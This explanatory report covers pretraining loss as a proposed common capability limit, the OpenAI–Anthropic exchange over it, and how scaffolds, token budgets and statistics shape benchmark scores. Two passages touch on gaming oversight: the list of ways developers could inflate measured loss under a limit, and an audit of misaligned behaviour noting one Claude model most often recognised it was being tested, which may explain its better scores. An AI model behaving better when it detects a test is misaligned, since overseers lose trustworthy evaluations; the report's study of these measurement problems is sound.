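Estimates of total progress should include post-training, but this is hard because developers seldom disclose how much compute they use for it. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models had a gain of about 10 over conventional ones on GPQA and a set of maths problems. Those models also wrote much longer answers, so they took more compute to run, which offset part of the saving in training. A measure based only on pretraining would miss the gain. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the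 same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

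## Using pretraining loss as a measure of capability

OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their models, although loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic replied twelve days later that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both companies' arguments included loss figures that developers usually keep secret.

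### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

To measure loss, a developer runs a pretrained model over text it hasn't trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets "I really like", and the developer looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". For a text of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*T*</sub>, the loss per token is

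loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*T*</sub>) / *T*.

The unit of loss is the *nat*. A token to which the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, one it gave 50% adds 0.69 nats, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6 nats.

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called "log-perplexity".

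Loss also measures how well a model can compress text, because better predictions make a smaller file. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store, if whoever decodes the file has the same model. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

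Loss per token is misleading when two models use different tokenizers. Here are two invented models tested on the same million bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Average token length | 4 bytes | 5 bytes |
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss over the whole text | 500,000 nats | 460,000 nats |
| Compressed size | 90,000 bytes | 83,000 bytes |
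| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but Model B compresses the text better. B's longer tokens are harder to guess, but it has fewer of them to guess. *Bits per byte* corrects for this by dividing the loss by the amount of text each token covers:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token).

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts nats to bits.

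### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods used to build AI systems harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

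According to 机器之心, he chose loss because it summarises many abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. His other reasons are that it might give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The table combines some of its figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心 report them, with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

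| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. If the losses are in nats per token, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For a program of 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.229 nats per token makes the whole program about 10<sup>99</sup> times as probable under the newer model.

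Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. But the link between 0.76 and mathematics was observed only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without a record of successful predictions, there is little reason to trust the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70.

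### Has progress become seven times faster?

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's figures to calculate how much progress in pretraining had accelerated. Cotra, Denain and a co-author plotted loss against release date and fitted a line with one bend, leaving the unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years.

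The fall is too large to dismiss, but the "seven times" figure is much less certain. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. The steep part of the line covers only nine months, and the earlier rate is so small that a slight error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the true rate before 2026 was 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the acceleration would be about fivefold.

A change of tokenizer could have caused an error of this kind. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and that its chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.861 per old token, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The chart would then understate progress in the early years, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

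The choice of test text could also matter. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Recent models train more on code, so their loss on code might fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models that anyone can download and found that their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other sources were strongly correlated. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models, which may have shifted towards code more sharply. OpenAI also says that its test sample is small.

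Even a perfectly measured acceleration might not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Two years of ordinary research could therefore have taken effect at once, along with chips the company hadn't been able to use fully. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research, and it dates from around March 2026, close to when METR's trend line bends. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but treats it as the default against which others should be judged. If it's right, the rate of progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

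The capability indices, however, haven't accelerated to match. METR suggested a reason in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so an index that lets them write at length may follow a different trend from loss. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. There may also be a simpler explanation. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's record as showing that almost all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. If that is right, total capability could have risen steadily while its main source changed.

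### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is valuable. It measures a pretrained model's ability to compress text, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers loss a better guide to capability than training compute, because algorithms have improved quickly. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single training run. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

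**Pretraining loss doesn't reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning.** GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

A model that has learned to work through a hard problem over thousands of tokens can have the same pretraining loss as one that hasn't, partly because loss measures how well a model predicts the next token directly, without reasoning first. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI found that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

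To estimate the size of this gap, Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date, using the same 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rise at a fixed loss was about 52% of the overall pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

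Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading companies. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. On the other hand, developers of downloadable models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, which may raise their models' scores at a given loss, while the leading companies have no stronger models to learn from.

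**Developers could easily raise their measured loss.** Researchers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to report a high one. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists several ways to do this without making the finished model worse. Developers usually lower the loss near the end of pretraining by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, and they could change that schedule. They could add other training objectives, or use text diffusion, which doesn't train the model with the usual loss. They could also leave the test text in a format that differs from the training data.

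Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, however capable it is otherwise.

Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose nothing by making it look worse. Kaplan argues that to get a lower score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and that auditors could more easily detect a false report. This is a strong argument against relying on a company's own loss figures. It matters less for research, where nobody benefits from a worse number. Common rules for the test text and its format would remove some opportunities for manipulation, though they wouldn't stop a company from changing how it trains to raise the loss.

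**A limit on pretraining loss could make models less safe.** If companies couldn't lower their loss further, Kaplan expects them to use smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. He considers this dangerous because reinforcement learning amplifies mistakes in how a task rewards the model, and Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks.

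Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training together. Anthropic's automated audit gave them scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which could account for some of its good behaviour. The comparison also doesn't directly test the case he worries about, in which a company gives a small model far more reinforcement learning than usual.

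Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of what models can do once all their training is complete, including how much they speed up AI research. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Kaplan points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. A codebase full of standard phrases is easier to predict than one full of unusual names, so the same model could get very different losses on the two.

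Measuring loss in bits per byte would correct for differences between tokenizers, but not for differences between texts. Every text contains some details that no model could predict, so the loss can't fall below a certain floor. The loss fell 15% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.279) to Fable 5.2 (0.237). If the floor for Anthropic's code were 0.15, that would be about a third of the largest possible reduction. Percentage reductions at two companies are therefore not strictly comparable either, because their texts may have different floors.

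The shapes of the curves are more informative, because a change of unit stretches the whole curve equally. If a company's loss falls twice as fast this year as last year, that is true in any unit. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the company's internal model of that November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. The later rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, a much smaller acceleration than METR's figure for OpenAI.

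This comparison uses only four points, and one of them is an unreleased model of the kind METR excluded. But it gives some support to gw's explanation, since a backlog at OpenAI would bend OpenAI's loss trend more sharply than Anthropic's. The backlog probably isn't the full explanation, because Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster.

To compare the heights of the curves, companies would need to test their pretrained models on the same text and report bits per byte. Ivanov showed that this is practical for downloadable models by testing them on nine collections of text newer than the models' training data and adjusting the losses for each model's tokenizer. Outsiders can't do the same for OpenAI or Anthropic without access to their pretrained models, so the companies would have to run the test themselves or grant that access.

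They would also have to agree on the text. Ivanov found that losses on individual collections didn't always correlate as strongly as losses on the mixtures, so a narrow choice of text could favor a company that had trained heavily on one kind of writing. The text would also need to be replaced regularly, since developers could train on it once it became public. Even a perfect shared text wouldn't resolve Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning.

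## How test conditions change a benchmark score

Most comparisons of finished models rely on benchmark scores instead of pretraining loss, but a benchmark score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and get scores ten points apart, even if neither makes a mistake.

### One item, from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source programming projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the project's code, which it must change to fix the problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains how Epoch AI runs this test.

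The evaluator first writes a prompt. Epoch AI's prompt describes the problem, gives the available tools and number of tokens, and instructs the model not to change the project's tests. Without that last instruction, a model might fix the bug but still fail because it renamed a function that the tests call by its old name.

Some evaluators also put solved examples in the prompt (*few-shot* prompting). The examples must not come from the benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) threw out their results for one customer-service scaffold after discovering that its examples included test items.

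For simple questions, the wording of the prompt matters less than it used to. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, each with a different prompt. Their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks each token, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the score ranged from 74% to 80%. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

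The scaffold then runs the model in a loop where the model takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result and chooses the next action. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the human solution. It also limits the model to 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens of earlier conversation that the model rereads.

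The machine that runs the model's commands also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processor use. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. But going from three times the recommended resources to no limit reduced crashes by only 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of statistics software, which fails on a machine with too little memory, while others avoid the problem by writing the code for the mathematics themselves.

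Finally, a program runs the project's tests, and the model gets one point if they pass and none if they fail. For a multiple-choice question, a program can instead check that the answer exactly matches the right letter. Free-form answers usually need a person or another model to judge them, and the choice of judging model can change the score considerably. People may be stricter than programs. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three projects reviewed code that had passed the tests and would have rejected much of it.

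The same attempts can produce different success rates depending on the pass mark, even when the grader stays the same. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divided each of 300 work tasks into several parts and gave credit for each completed part. About 49% of attempts earned at least 80% of the available credit, and 26% earned all of it.

### Several attempts at the same item

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving an item each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. This measure is *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on each one,

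pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

*Majority voting* also uses several attempts, but the system submits only the most common answer. This works better when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. With three attempts, the right answer must come up at least twice to win if the wrong attempts all give the same answer, but once is enough to tie if the wrong answers are all different.

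| Scoring rule for three attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Only the first attempt counts | 40% |
| Any success counts (pass@3) | 78% |
| Majority vote, wrong answers all the same | 35% |
| Majority vote, wrong answers all different, ties broken at random | 50% |
| All three attempts must succeed | 6% |

These figures apply to a single item. A model that averages 40% on a whole benchmark won't necessarily reach 78% with three attempts. If it always solves the same 40% of the items and never solves the others, extra attempts won't raise its score.

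Pass@*k* is a reasonable measure when there is a way to check which answer is right, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. It is misleading for a patient who gets three different diagnoses and can't tell which is correct.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of feedback helps. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), let models submit up to 999 answers to each item. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the score by 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, but by 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because an item counted as solved if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on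 HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The same researchers compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. When a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, using ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts. A model can answer an exam question briefly and have plenty of tokens left for another try, but it may need the whole budget for a long mathematical investigation.

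### How much the scaffold matters

On tasks that require tools, changing the scaffold can move the score by more than the usual gap between leading models. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Epoch AI found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness".

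Yao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points, partly because the model had trouble selecting tools in one scaffold. The smaller gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated. Each combination ran only once, so random variation would separate the highest of the seven scores from the lowest even if all the scaffolds were equally good.

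Specialised scaffolds don't always improve a model's results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured the length of task that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's default scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, and nearly all the differences could have been due to chance. But the scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by up to 40-fold, so it may sometimes affect the cost much more than the score.

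Small tests can make these effects look larger than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks from 67% to 40%. The test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and random variation between runs could account for about two of them.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. The results varied greatly by benchmark:

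| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains are uncertain because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget also gave the models more guesses, so part of the gain resembles the effect of pass@*k* scoring more than the effect of deeper thinking.

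Tokens matter on the two programming benchmarks, despite the small gains there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. Evaluators already allow several million tokens on these benchmarks, so the usual budgets capture most of that improvement.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that an AI system uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

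A low token limit can also hide progress, because newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder items and by solving them more consistently. These models used fewer tokens on only some of the benchmarks.

*Reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before each action or answer, has less predictable effects. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort for four models across several benchmarks and scaffolds. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave an equal or lower score. Their abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result, since the 21 include ties and are not far above half of the comparisons. For the three Claude models, "high" effort also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues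 later gave their models for each step. The experiment is good evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these 2025 models, but weak evidence about current models with much larger reasoning budgets.

### Plotting scores against cost

If a score depends on the budget, the score alone doesn't show how much the evaluator spent to get it. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations of AI agents should control for cost, and plotted accuracy against cost. The most useful systems on such a graph lie on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other system is both cheaper and at least as accurate.

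A buyer can also combine two systems. Suppose one solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 60% at $3 per task. Sending half the tasks to each would solve 50% at an average of $2. A third system that solves 45% at $2 would be a worse choice than this mix, even though it is cheaper than the second system and more accurate than the first.

Kapoor and colleagues plotted score against cost for nine benchmarks, and the most expensive model was on the frontier for only one. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 to test, about nine times the $171 for GPT-5 in another, but their scores were within two points of each other.

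To plot score against token budget without running the test separately at every budget, evaluators can give the model one large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it solved each item. The score at 1 million tokens is then the share of items solved by that point. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. This method may underestimate performance at small budgets, because a model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked faster.

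The choice between dollars and tokens also affects the result. Claude Opus 4.1 was on Kapoor and colleagues' frontier for one of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in dollars, and for three when they counted tokens. Dollars are more useful to someone buying today, but prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release. Token counts don't depend on prices, but they aren't strictly comparable between models that differ in size or tokenizer.

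The main argument against curves is that they are expensive. AISI found the usual logarithmic gains on cyber tasks, so the end of the curve costs far more to measure than the beginning. A company choosing a chatbot has little reason to pay for this, but an evaluator checking whether a well-funded criminal could misuse a model has good reason to, because the criminal might spend that much too.

### How much of a gap is chance

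Even if the conditions never change, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points either way.

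Now suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 items. The standard error of the difference is

SE<sub>difference</sub> = √(SE<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + SE<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2*r* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on individual items. If the results are independent, *r* is zero and the 95% margin is 5.1 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.7, the margin shrinks to 2.8 points and the lead is statistically significant. The number of items each model gets right shows why:

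| | Independent results | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 308 items | 367 items |
| Only A right | 92 items | 33 items |
| Only B right | 77 items | 18 items |
| Both models wrong | 23 items | 82 items |
| A's lead, with 95% margin | 3 points ± 5.1 | 3 points ± 2.8 |

Model A leads by 15 items in both columns. In the first column, the models disagree on 169 items, and a split of 92 to 77 could easily happen by chance. In the second, they disagree on only 51, and a split of 33 to 18 is harder to attribute to chance.

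Miller recommends this paired comparison because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, which makes the comparison more precise without extra testing. But it requires both models' results on each question, or at least the correlation between them. If two companies publish only their overall scores, a reader has to use the wider margin of error.

A benchmark score is more uncertain when the questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. In Miller's analysis of Anthropic's models, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

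Many benchmarks have too few questions to detect the differences people care about. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, an evaluator needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect with the same probability is 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Repeating the questions averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for too few questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent, since this can change the score and even increase the error.

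These margins don't include differences in scaffolds or hardware, so Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

### Why developers and outsiders get different scores

On simple tests, developers' own scores are usually close to independent results. Epoch AI compared eight published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results and found no statistically significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves. Six of these were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. The check was lenient because Epoch AI's error margins include the uncertainty from which questions are in the benchmark. Both sides used the same questions, so a paired comparison might have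 detected smaller differences.

Scores can differ more on agentic benchmarks. A developer knows which scaffold and settings suit its model, and can report the best result from several setups. It also has direct access to the model, whereas outsiders often run downloadable models on other companies' servers. When Epoch AI tested several of these hosts, some cut answers short or returned nothing, and one ignored the reasoning-effort setting. The choice of interface can also affect scores, and MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

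Evaluators don't always use the same items from a benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI uses 484 because the other 16 didn't run reliably on its machines. The omissions probably have little effect. Leaving out the 16 items that Epoch AI omits would change one published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Outside evaluators can also underestimate a model. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested the main models. The models scored significantly higher, although they hadn't changed. Plotting the old and new scores on one graph would make better testing look like progress in AI.

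### Identical conditions or the best conditions for each

Evaluators can avoid some of these differences by testing every model in the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one simple scaffold for all models instead of the developers' own.

However, identical conditions may not suit every model equally well. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. Two models from Yao and colleagues' comparison show how this can change a ranking:

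| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68.7 | 60.0 |
| Codex | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| OpenCode | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| OpenClaw | 64.3 | 67.3 |

DeepSeek's model leads by almost 9 points in Claude Code, but Kimi's leads by 3 points in OpenClaw. If each model uses its best scaffold, they tie at 69.5. For a company that already uses Claude Code, the Claude Code result is the relevant one. For claims about the models themselves, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing them in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

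A safety evaluator usually needs to test each model under its best conditions, but the result then depends on how much work went into finding them. If one team spends a month improving its scaffold and another spends a day, the first team's model may score higher because of the extra engineering. A team may also choose a scaffold that happens to do well on the test items. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on another. Their method raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points compared with one shared scaffold, but hardly changed the average score. A well-chosen shared scaffold may therefore be fairer than the largest gaps between scaffolds suggest.

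To track progress over time, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same rules and at matched token budgets, over a range wide enough to show what newer models can do with more. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor test each new release in both the developer's preferred setup and a standard one, and publish both scores. For Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the two scores might be 55.4% with Claude Code and 45.9% with the standard scaffold. A buyer could then see that almost ten points of the higher score depend on using Anthropic's own tool.

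## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

Even under ideal test conditions, a score only measures how well a model did on one set of questions. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model reasons well. Drawing that broader conclusion from the score requires an argument, and a benchmark has construct validity to the extent that the argument holds.

### From olympiad problems to reasoning

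Suppose a model scores 90% on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, compare two conclusions that someone might draw from such a result. One is that the model can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, which is a small step that anyone with the textbook can check. The other is that the model has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning, which is a much bigger step. The still broader claim that the model "reasons well" depends on at least six premises:

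| Premise | Evidence it needs | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved the problems and didn't just remember the answers | A similar score on new problems | Content |
| The problems cover everything that "reasoning" includes | A definition of reasoning, and a check that the problems sample all its parts | Content |
| The score agrees with a standard of reasoning that people already trust | A correlation with that standard, such as expert ratings of the models' arguments | Criterion |
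| Models with higher scores later do better at tasks that require reasoning | Results on those tasks, collected after the test | Predictive |
| Other reasoning tests give similar results | Strong correlations with those tests | Convergent |
| Tests of other abilities, such as factual recall, give different results | Weaker correlations with those tests | Discriminant |

*Content validity* is how fairly a test's questions sample what the test is supposed to cover. The second premise is the weakest here. An olympiad problem supplies all the necessary information and has a solution that judges can check. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiad problems hardly test.

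A test has *criterion validity* when its scores agree with an outside standard. This is called *predictive validity* when the standard is a later outcome, such as how well a new employee does the job. But there is no agreed standard of reasoning to compare an olympiad score with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out construct validity for cases where no single outcome is good enough to define the quality being measured. They also argued that a test can become better than the standard that first supported it. People accepted the thermometer partly because it agreed with their sense of touch, and later trusted it more than touch because its readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat.

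A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with tests of different abilities. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. A strong correlation with an established anxiety scale supports anxiety as the explanation, and a negligible correlation with career aims counts against ambition. Similarly, some models might get a higher olympiad score because they are better at everything. Ruling this out would require the score to correlate more strongly with other reasoning tests than with, for example, a geography quiz.

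A score that fails some of these checks can still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a benchmark just because it doesn't fully measure reasoning, since it may be good evidence for a narrower claim about competition maths.

### How benchmark developers support their claims

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often developers provide this kind of evidence. It reviewed papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

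About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Nobody can check whether a benchmark's questions cover all of "reasoning", for example, without knowing what reasoning includes.

Developers often chose questions for convenience. In 12% of the benchmarks, they took all the questions from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27% they took some of them that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths contest that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

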